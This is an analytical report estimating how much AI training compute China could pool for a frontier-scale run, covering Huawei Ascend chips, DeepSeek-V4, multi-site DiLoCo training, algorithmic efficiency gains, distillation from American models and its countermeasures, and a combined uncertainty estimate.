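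Cunningham estimates that it takes eight to ten of Huawei's 910Cs or 950DTs to do as much training as one of Nvidia's current GB300 chips, but only about three to five to generate as much text. Huang's "4x, 10x" is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many Huawei chips can replace one Nvidia chip. But Huawei would have to make several times as many chips as Nvidia to keep up, and in 2026 it is making about a quarter as many.

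Other Chinese manufacturers can't easily make up the shortfall. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025. Each maker has its own software, interconnects and number formats. Several Chinese platforms can send separate jobs to different brands of chip, but Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training one model across multiple brands. The smaller brands could still take over experiments and customer requests, which would free the Ascends for the main run.

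Larger single-brand clusters are on the way. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Sugon showed the first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 chips at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports that JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads plan another. Both reports come from state media, and neither mentions a model trained on such a cluster.

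### The case of DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek is the most closely watched test of whether a leading Chinese developer can do without Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's first attempt was to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI treats this as a sign that CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, was still immature.

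DeepSeek released a preview of its next large model, V4, on 24 April 2026. Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training, and DeepSeek acknowledged using Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. These statements don't establish which chips were used for which stages of training. As Cunningham points out, "training" covers several stages, and Huawei didn't name one.

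In July, a transcript leaked online of a private session in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions. In it, he reportedly says that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated by the leak and that DeepSeek then paused its fundraising, which suggests the transcript is genuine.

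Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascends could serve DeepSeek's current customers and do much of its post-training. But they are far too few for a frontier pre-training run. If they were all 910Cs working as efficiently as assumed above, they would take more than seven years to match Grok 4's pre-training.

The clearest report of V4 training on Huawei hardware concerns post-training, which follows the main training run. According to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen post-trained the largest V4 model on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. They updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, which is harder than adjusting a small part of the model. DeepSeek isn't listed as a participant, and the account comes from a social media post by the Shenzhen government.

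There is decent evidence that Ascend chips can post-train a model of V4's size, but none that V4 was pre-trained on them. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

This could change soon. On 30 September, DeepSeek released versions of its main programming tools for Ascend, which will also help other Chinese developers because anyone can download them. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028, but Epoch AI still puts Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. If DeepSeek did a full pre-training run on Ascend and documented the hardware in a technical report, that would be much better evidence than either opinion.

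### Training across several sites

With ordinary training, it is impractical for a country to leave its chips in many buildings and connect them, because the chips would spend most of their time exchanging data. In the earlier example, each copy of the model has 800 gigabytes of gradients to share after every step. Two sites joined by a line of 100 gigabits per second would calculate for 7.5 seconds and then need 64 seconds to swap gradients, so they would spend only about 10% of their time calculating.

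DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) gets around this by exchanging data rarely. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. If the two sites exchange data once every 100 steps, they calculate for 750 seconds and wait for 64, so they are busy 92% of the time. They can also keep calculating during the exchange, which further reduces the time lost to waiting.

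Between exchanges, the sites' copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them can undo some of what each has learned. The sites may therefore need more compute to reach the same quality, though how much more is uncertain. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reviews follow-up work by Charles and colleagues, who found that DiLoCo did better than ordinary training in some settings and worked better as models grew. The review also notes that the method tolerates sites that drop out and rejoin, as half-used datacenters might. In 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* addressed how to keep such runs going through failures.

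*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a model with 107 billion parameters over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and calls it the largest model trained that way at the time. Sending the whole model once over that connection, at two bytes per parameter, would take almost half an hour, so the result is strong evidence that the method needs little communication. It is weaker evidence that the method works at the scale of a frontier run, because even a large model uses little compute if it is trained briefly. No published run of this kind is known to have come near 5e26 FLOP.

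If sites exchanged updates only rarely, each could in principle also use its own brand of chip, because the sites only have to share parameters. But every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model the size of LongCat would fill at least 200 Ascend 910Cs or 400 910Bs before it processed any text. Centres with a few hundred chips could barely take part, and each would contribute very little.

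Joining a few large campuses is more realistic than joining a hundred small ones. Huawei's Horinger campus and the VNET campus, both in Inner Mongolia and both probably using 910Cs, together have about 204,000 H100e. At 30% efficiency and 60% productive time, they could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in a little over five months, if infrequent synchronization didn't slow training and the owners stopped all other work.

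Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips much better. Most of the training time goes into generating possible answers, which separate copies of the model can do without exchanging data. A remote site needs an up-to-date copy of the model and sends back only text and scores. Copying a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. If the copies arrive late, the answers come from a slightly outdated model, which limits how far the work can spread. One tightly connected cluster still has to update the parameters.

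Generating answers also depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so China's 1.5 million H20s would be far more useful here than in pre-training. Since post-training has grown much faster than pre-training, a count of H100e in large clusters probably understates what China could do in post-training a frontier model, though this doesn't make the pre-training run any easier.

### Could Beijing order the chips pooled?

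In theory, China's chips could supply enough compute. Blablová and Rahman calculated in mid-2025 that Chinese-made chips could together perform about 1e28 operations a year at full speed, or 20 times Grok 4's training compute. They didn't think this was enough for a leading model, because dozens of developers shared the chips, many were being used to serve customers, and large Ascend clusters had a poor record of efficiency. ChinaTalk similarly argues that China would have to concentrate its compute more than any American company does, even though its developers compete fiercely.

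A state could override that competition. Huawei owns the Horinger campus, Alibaba runs the one at Zhangbei, and local governments and state companies own many of the centres with few customers. Beijing already tells companies which chips they may import, so it could probably make a few large owners cooperate. The smuggled Nvidia chips would be harder to collect, since their buyers have reasons to hide them.

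The chips most useful for a training run are also the busiest. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends would supply less than 4% of the 430,000 needed for a run like Grok 4's, and taking them would leave the company short of capacity for its customers. To get the rest, the government would have to take chips from many more services, including the assistants and business tools that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance run. Companies could keep their services going by lending chips only at night, but that works only for generating reinforcement-learning answers, not for a pre-training run that has to continue for months.

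Moving chips into one place takes longer than seizing them. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that Huawei hopes to deliver complete AI datacenters in four to six months and has worked on more than 130 such projects. If a relocated cluster took that long to start and then trained for 100 days, the model would be ready seven to nine months after the order. By then, the largest training runs would have roughly tripled in size if they kept growing fivefold a year.

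Huang's empty datacenters would help less than he suggests. One Atlas 950 cabinet weighs 1.7 tonnes, needs liquid cooling and draws about 100 kilowatts, as much as 40 of China's standard 2.5-kilowatt racks. Many of the empty halls would need new cooling and power distribution, and possibly stronger floors. Moving a CloudMatrix system also means reconnecting thousands of optical links, and eight-chip Nvidia servers would need a new network to connect them.

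China's existing schemes for sharing compute, such as the Wuxi platform, help customers find chips for separate jobs, which is easier than joining scattered chips into one training run. Even if all 20 of the platform's datacenters could train a single model together at 40% efficiency, they would take about 11 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's.

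## Could a rival match the model with less compute?

Repeating Grok 4's training run would take about 146,000 H100s running for 100 days, but a rival that only wants an equally capable model may need fewer. A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic a developer did, but it is a poor measure of how much the model learned. Cleaner text, a better design, or a better balance between model size and the amount of training text can each produce a stronger model from the same arithmetic. Grok 4's run also probably overstates the compute a rival would need, because Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the model as probably inefficient for its size.

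A rival can save compute by inventing better methods, copying methods that others have developed, or training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Only inventing better methods could put it ahead, because copying and distillation mainly help it follow.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million model

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This is the source of the claim in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* that DeepSeek trained its model for just $6 million. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

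The $5.6 million covers only the final run. As DeepSeek pointed out, it leaves out the research and experiments that came before. It also leaves out salaries and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. The figure is a rental price, so it doesn't show what owning the cluster would cost. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu found at MiniMax and OpenAI, the compute for the whole research effort would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

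V3's training run cost several times less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which apparently cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That is a fairer comparison than the one many people made, with the entire budgets of American companies. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, some 900 times the cost of V3's run, but that money paid for all of its experiments and models.

DeepSeek saved a lot of compute. Its chip-hours amount to about 4e24 FLOP at 40% efficiency, and Epoch AI gives the same figure for R1. Epoch AI estimates ten times as much, 4e25 FLOP, for OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 rivaled on some tests. But Epoch AI calls the o1 figure speculative, and part of the tenfold difference came from improvements in methods that everyone was making at the time.

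### How fast the required compute falls

Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects this estimate and several others. The table converts three of them into yearly factors.

| What falls | Yearly factor | Interval |
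|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for a fixed language-model performance | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Training compute for a fixed score at recognizing images | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Price of a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |

The last row measures the price of using a model, so it is only indirect evidence about training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year and attributes it to a 2024 study. This range is so close to the interval in the first row that the two are probably the same estimate.

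Direct measurement leaves the rate uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier one with less compute, and for gains in capability at a fixed compute budget. On the paper's capability scale, the yearly gain at a fixed budget ranges from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of 0.4. The paper warns that careless use of the method could turn a fivefold difference between two models released a month apart into a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times.

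Researchers also dispute whether a rival with few chips gets these gains at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text. Both save more compute in larger runs. If that's right, the measured rate of progress partly reflects the growth in run size, and a country limited to small runs would see less improvement. The result relies on extrapolating from experiments to much larger models, though.

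For a run of 5e26 FLOP, the difference between a threefold and a sixfold gain is large:

| Years later | FLOP needed at 3× a year | H100s for 100 days | FLOP needed at 6× a year | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5e26 | 146,000 | 5e26 | 146,000 |
| 1 | 1.7e26 | 49,000 | 8.3e25 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 5.6e25 | 16,000 | 1.4e25 | 4,100 |

Huawei's Horinger campus would take about six months to repeat Grok 4's training run, but could do the 1.7e26 FLOP version in two months. So almost any country with a modern AI datacenter and capable engineers could eventually train a model that was once at the frontier.

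A rival that matched the model later with less compute would still be behind the frontier, because the leading developers use the same efficiency gains. Suppose the leader trains a model with 5e26 FLOP, and a rival uses the same amount a year later, when methods are three times as efficient. The rival's run is worth 1.5e27 FLOP by the old methods. If the leader's compute has grown fivefold in that year, to 2.5e27 FLOP, its new run is worth 7.5e27 by the old methods, and the rival is still behind by a factor of five.

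The same reasoning explains some of DeepSeek's saving. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the presumed base for o1, seven months before V3. Over seven months, a threefold yearly gain cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.9 and a sixfold gain by 2.8. The remaining factor of roughly 3.5 to 5 would come from DeepSeek's engineering, anything it copied, and errors in the o1 estimate.

### Could a rival invent its way ahead?

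A developer short of chips has reason to be inventive, because it has to economize and because a risky idea that fails wastes less compute than it would in a run many times larger. DeepSeek devised one method that reduces the memory a model needs while generating text and another that reduces the resources needed for reinforcement learning. Brookings points to Chinese companies' published research as evidence of genuine innovation. In November 2026, Z.ai claimed that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size, though only the company has said so.

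Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the leaders are more likely to find the next big improvement. Testing ideas at scale takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI and Google, which had plenty, developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice what DeepSeek offers, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Qian also cites research which found that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working in the United States in 2019, 87 were still there six years later.

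Better data, like better algorithms, could in principle let a rival match the model with less compute. But Qian notes that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat don't share their data. So Chinese and American developers pre-train on much the same text, most of it Western. For post-training, Chinese companies still buy specialized data and reinforcement-learning tasks.

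A breakthrough would also have to stay secret to give a rival a lasting advantage. Chinese developers have published many of their best ideas and released their models for anyone to download, so American companies can adopt whatever works. A state that wanted to use an algorithmic lead strategically would have to stop its developers from sharing their work this way.

### Copying methods, or stealing the model

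Knowing that something is possible helps a rival a good deal. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other companies.

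A follower that copies a method still has to work out the details and do a new training run, which takes perhaps three months, while the leader keeps improving. Even though they could copy others, MiniMax and Z.ai spent several times more on research than on final runs. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, especially since the leaders copy too.

A follower can buy some training inputs for less by waiting, then spend the savings on chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how companies that sell training data and reinforcement-learning tasks charge the first buyers a premium and often sell the same material for far less some months later.

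A rival that stole the finished model would not need to do the training run. Fist, Khan and colleagues think well-resourced state hackers can already steal a model's parameters and that AI companies can't currently prevent it (*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Institute for Progress, 2026). The rival would then need chips only to run the model, unless it wanted to train a successor.

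### What distillation saves

Distillation in the strict sense requires detailed information about the stronger model's predictions. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies don't expose this information to paying users. People accuse Chinese developers of using a simpler method, in which they send a stronger model a very large number of questions, record the answers and any visible reasoning, and train their own model to produce the same text.

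DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a test of competition mathematics and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 97.3% and 71.5% for R1. The version with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 83.9% in mathematics, but only 33.8% in science, not far above guessing. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold for the science questions and by a factor of 100 or more for mathematics.

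A single test is a poor guide to a model's general ability, and there is less evidence on broad capabilities. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. They do nearly as well on many tests but noticeably worse on those that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI guesses from this evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold.

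Distillation requires a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the FBI and two other US agencies also accused Chinese developers the same month of extracting capabilities from American models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 and credits design changes.

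Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips. A small model can't hold all the knowledge in a large one, so a developer still has to pre-train a large model of its own before distilling much from Claude. The model also needs reinforcement learning to reason well on unfamiliar tasks, and distillation can shorten that training but not replace it.

### The Institute for Progress's 13 months

The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how much of China's position comes from distillation, in a calculation described by ChinaTalk. America's top developers have about 16 times as much compute as China's, counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have historically risen with compute, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The Institute uses evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about half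 of that lead, or 6.5 months.

A rough check is possible with the growth rates given earlier. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, the leaders' effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) grows 15-fold a year. A rival that is 16 times behind but growing at the same rate then trails by:

lead in years = log(16) ÷ log(15) ≈ 1.02

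That is about 12 months, close to the Institute's figure. The lead is a little under 10 months if efficiency improves sixfold, and 15 months if it improves by a factor of 1.8, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' interval.

Because the relationship is logarithmic, recovering half the lead is equivalent to having four times as many chips, and 80,000 Hours presents the result this way. The table holds the Institute's 13 months fixed and varies the saving from distillation.

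| Compute saved by distillation | Remaining US advantage | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 13 months |
| 2× | 8-fold | about 10 months |
| 4× | 4-fold | 6.5 months |
| 8× | 2-fold | about 3 months |

Epoch AI's "several-fold" would fit any of the last three rows, so the split between compute and distillation is much less certain than it looks from the 6.5. The Institute's result also matches the measured lag, but this doesn't confirm it, because copied methods, cheaper data and Chinese inventions shorten the lag too. If the true lead without any help is 10 months and Chinese models are seven months behind, distillation and everything else together account for only three months.

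The 16-fold ratio is also uncertain. In August, Fist and colleagues put America's compute advantage at about tenfold and its lead at about eight months, and cited an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add seven more months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes the 16-fold figure as an advantage in training compute, while ChinaTalk describes it as an advantage in total compute. The two ratios can differ because a company with little compute can put a larger share of it into one run. Still, an error in the ratio has a limited effect on the estimated lead. With a tenfold advantage, the same method gives a lead of 11 months.

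A bigger concern is that the historical relationship between compute and capability comes largely from years when pre-training dominated. Distillation helps most in post-training, which has since become the larger part of training, so the R1 experiments from early 2025 may understate how much compute distillation saves today. The calculation also treats China as a single average developer. It implies that halving China's compute would add only about three months to the lead, yet Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its rented chips.

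### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single index and measures how long ago an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a more recent Epoch AI comparison that puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

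Government evaluators get similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. According to Chris McGuire, in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, American and British officials later assessed Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, and concluded that it was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand, so K3's performance doesn't show what China could do with the chips it has at home.

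Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Stanford University found China had nearly closed it, based partly on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 there and the best Chinese model 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini at the same rate, so Arena votes are a weak test of whether a rival has matched a frontier model.

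The benchmark lags probably understate the American lead, because they count from public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag to account for this. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and distillation makes this easier. The model then does worse on other work.

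### Defences against distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says the success rate of testers trying to recover the hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

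Some ways around them already exist. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models. In programming, much of what a distiller wants is still visible, because the model edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer. A Chinese developer can check the resulting code automatically and use it for further reinforcement learning.

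The defences seem to be slowing some companies down. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but didn't. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the defences, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, and another source said they had also slowed Moonshot. Both sources are anonymous. The November restrictions on rented chips came at almost the same time as the defences, so it will be hard to separate their effects. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to nine months.

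If distillation really does cut the lag by 6.5 months, blocking it completely should eventually push the lag towards 13 months. A partial block may do much less, because a follower can learn from any strong model it can still access. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

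## What does a full estimate look like, and how wrong could it be?

A rival that wants to repeat a frontier run, and not just match the model later, still needs the chips. For China, multiplying four numbers gives a rough idea of how many it could put into one run:

usable chips = stock × share fit for training × share free or reassigned × share that can be joined

The table illustrates this estimate with low, central and high values, which are not forecasts. The stock comes from published counts, but the three shares are judgements, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones from the same evidence.

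| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock inside China, late 2026 (H100e) | 2.0 million | 3.6 million | 4.8 million |
| Share fit for training | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Share free or reassigned | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Share that can be joined | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Usable chips (H100e) | 18,000 | 203,000 | 1.4 million |

The central estimate of the chip stock is the Institute for Progress's October figure, excluding rented chips because Washington can cut off access to them. The low estimate adds 300,000 H100e for 2026 to the 1.7 million implied by Epoch AI's lowest smuggling estimate for the end of 2025. The high estimate is ChinaTalk's newer total of about 6 million, minus the fifth that Chinese companies rent.

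The low value for chips fit for training is about 29% of the central stock. It counts only Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells, nearly all of them smuggled. Adding all of Huawei's 910Cs and 950DTs and the old A100s and A800s brings the share to about 60%. The central value counts roughly half of the Huawei chips, because many of them may have poor links. According to Blablová and Rahman, the 910C ordinarily uses a standard connection called PCIe 4.0, and Nvidia's own links are more than ten times as fast. Huawei's CloudMatrix systems have much better links, but based on Huawei's sales claims, they contain only a third to 60% of all 910Cs.

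How many chips a government could reassign depends partly on who owns them. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus Explained* cites 2024 investment figures from the Chinese magazine Caijing. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together expected to spend over 130 billion yuan, the state telecom operators planned to spend 84.5 billion, and local governments and state companies invested at least 27.5 billion in ten months. The state's share is about 46% of the total. The high value of 60% assumes that Beijing takes all of the state's share and some private capacity, while the low value covers only what owners could spare with little disruption. The central value of 25% is close to the 22% of OpenAI's fleet that a run of 1.3e27 FLOP would have occupied at the end of 2025.

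At the central values, 405,000 H100e are fit for training and free. Joining half of them would produce a system about as large as Huawei's Horinger campus and the VNET campus combined. Joining 30%, the low value, would produce one the size of the VNET campus alone. Joining 80%, the high value, would require many sites to train one model together, which nobody has done at this scale.

The next table shows how long the usable chips would need for each of the three run sizes at 40% efficiency.

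| Run | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 2.2 years | 72 days | 11 days |
| 1.3e27 FLOP (the guess for Mythos 5) | 5.8 years | 188 days | 28 days |
| 5e27 FLOP (hypothetical) | 22 years | 2 years | 106 days |

In the central case, China has enough chips to repeat Grok 4's run within 100 days, but the larger run guessed for Mythos 5 would take about six months. If the chips are Huawei's, and the cluster runs at 30% efficiency and makes progress only 60% of the time, the same 203,000 H100e would take 160 days for Grok 4's run and 14 months for the larger one.

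### Checking the result against real clusters

The Horinger campus is a simpler case because it has one owner, one location and mostly one kind of chip, so the shares matter much less. Epoch AI puts the campus's speed at 1.60e20 8-bit operations per second. Halving that for 16-bit arithmetic and assuming 40% efficiency gives 3.2e19 FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 5e26 FLOP takes about 180 days. At 30% efficiency it takes 240 days, and if the cluster also loses 40% of its time to failures and delays, it takes 400 days.

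Epoch AI expects another building to bring the campus to 104,000 H100e around 22 December 2026, which would cut the run from 180 days to 141. By early 2028, when Grok 4 will be two and a half years old, Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e, enough to finish in 104 days.

Even in this simple case, the estimated training time varies widely, because the number of chips depends on how full the racks are. The run would take about a year with half-full racks and 30% efficiency, or four and a half months with full racks and 40% efficiency.

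Chinese developers seem to train on far fewer chips than the central estimate allows. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, identifies the hardware behind several models from their published parameters. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers, and the number of cores in the chip affects where each number ends up. Some of these values survive training, such as those for words that never appeared in the training text, so researchers can test which chip reproduces them. Six Chinese models released since April 2026 match Nvidia's Blackwells.

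The group also estimated how many chips the runs needed. A Russian account, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), gives 4,500 Blackwells for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. The K3 cluster would be about 11,000 H100e, an eighteenth of the central estimate. Over two and a half months at 40% efficiency, it could do about 3e25 FLOP, closer to GPT-4's training run than to Grok 4's. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers aren't confident in their chip counts. The White House says the K3 chips were in Thailand, not China.

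A company's choice of cluster doesn't limit what a government could assemble. But if 203,000 H100e really are within reach, it is surprising that no Chinese company is known to have used even a third that many. The most likely explanation is that the chips belong to many competing owners who are already using them.

### Which factor matters most

The table changes one factor at a time from its low value to its high value and keeps the others at their central values.

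| Factor changed | Lowest result (H100e) | Highest result (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share free or reassigned | 81,000 | 486,000 | 6 |
| Share that can be joined | 122,000 | 324,000 | 2.7 |
| Stock | 113,000 | 270,000 | 2.4 |
| Share fit for training | 135,000 | 270,000 | 2 |

A training run of 1.3e27 FLOP needs 380,000 H100s to finish in 100 days. The share of chips that are free or reassigned is the only input that can, on its own, raise the estimate above that number. Yet most of the published research is about the total stock of chips. A perfect count of China's chips would remove a factor of 2.4 in uncertainty, but the uncertainty about the share is larger. Better data on fleet utilization would help, but the share also depends on how much disruption Beijing would accept, which can't be determined from satellite images or sales records.

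Beijing's decision on whether to let the Nvidia H200s now in Hong Kong into the mainland could change the result more than any of these factors except the share of chips that are free. About 600,000 of them are being held there without import approval, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. They are all of one type, and none is in use yet. If Beijing let them in and gave them all to one developer, that developer could complete a run of 1.3e27 FLOP in 63 days at 40% efficiency, after several months of installation. The chips would increase the central stock by only 17% but quadruple the number usable for one run.

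### One run, a whole programme and a moving frontier

The central estimate of the compute available for a single run is enough to train Grok 4 and about half of what Mythos 5 is guessed to need. A government could make up the difference by training for twice as long.

For a development programme, the share of chips that can be joined into one cluster hardly matters, because experiments fit on smaller clusters. The central estimate therefore rises to 405,000 H100e. If final runs take the same share of research compute as they did at OpenAI and MiniMax, a programme built around a run of Grok 4's size would use 177,000 to 417,000 H100s all year. A programme built around a run of 1.3e27 FLOP would use 460,000 to 1.1 million, which is above the central estimate.

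The chips would have to stay with that programme. Companies might tolerate losing a quarter of the country's training hardware for 100 days, but a permanent loss would hurt their other products every year. A single developer would also need nearly all of that hardware. DeepSeek, one of China's best developers, reportedly had about 16,000 Huawei chips in the summer of 2026.

Keeping pace with the frontier is even harder. If the largest run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would need about 1.5 million H100e for 100 days at the end of 2026, seven times the central estimate. Compute inside China has been growing by about 80% a year. If both rates continued for another year and the shares stayed the same, the shortfall would grow from sevenfold to twentyfold. The Council on Foreign Relations uses a slower frontier growth rate, 4.2-fold a year since 2018, but the shortfall would still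 be about 17-fold.

American developers may not keep up that pace either. If Nvidia ships what Epoch AI expects, the world's stock of AI compute will little more than double in 2026, so training runs can grow fivefold a year only if they use a growing share of it. If the largest runs grew only as fast as that stock, China's shortfall would grow by about a fifth a year.

### How the errors combine

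The high estimate is 77 times the low one, although no single factor varies by more than sixfold, because the low estimate sets all four factors to their lowest values and the high estimate sets all four to their highest. If the errors are independent, such extremes are unlikely. If we also treat each factor's range as a 90% interval and assume the errors multiply, the 90% interval for the result is about 50,000 to 500,000 H100e. The median is 158,000, a little below the central estimate, because most of the factors' central values are nearer the high end of their ranges.

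The table gives the chance that China has enough usable chips to complete each run in 100 days at 40% efficiency. In the last column, all four errors go in the same direction.

| Run | Independent errors | Errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP | 54% | 52% |
| 1.3e27 FLOP | 11% | 25% |
| 5e27 FLOP | under 0.1% | 5% |

These percentages are only as reliable as the judgements behind them. They depend heavily on whether the errors are related, and also on efficiency. If the run had to use Huawei's chips at 30% efficiency, with 60% of the time productive, the chance of repeating Grok 4's run in 100 days would fall from 54% to about 15%.

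Some of the errors are clearly related. Smuggled chips are mostly good for training, so an estimate that misses them underestimates both the stock and the share fit for training. If China had smuggled in 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025 (the top of Epoch AI's interval) instead of 660,000, the central estimate of the stock would be 26% larger, but the number of chips fit for training would rise by 58%. A determined government would also raise two shares at once, by taking more chips and by bringing them together.

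Other errors partly cancel out. Owners of smuggled chips have reasons to hide them and tend to hold them in smaller batches, so a higher smuggling total probably means a smaller share of the chips could join one run. Nobody has measured any of these relationships, and the true figure is probably between the two columns.

### What an H100-equivalent hides

The chip stock is counted in H100e, which measures 8-bit speed, while the training requirement assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Comparing the two works only until developers switch to 8-bit training. The 8-bit speed of older chips such as the A100 applies to whole numbers, which are useful for running a model but not for normal training. If Huawei's 910C gains nothing from 8-bit training either, it is worth only 0.4 of an H100 in an 8-bit run, half its H100e rating.

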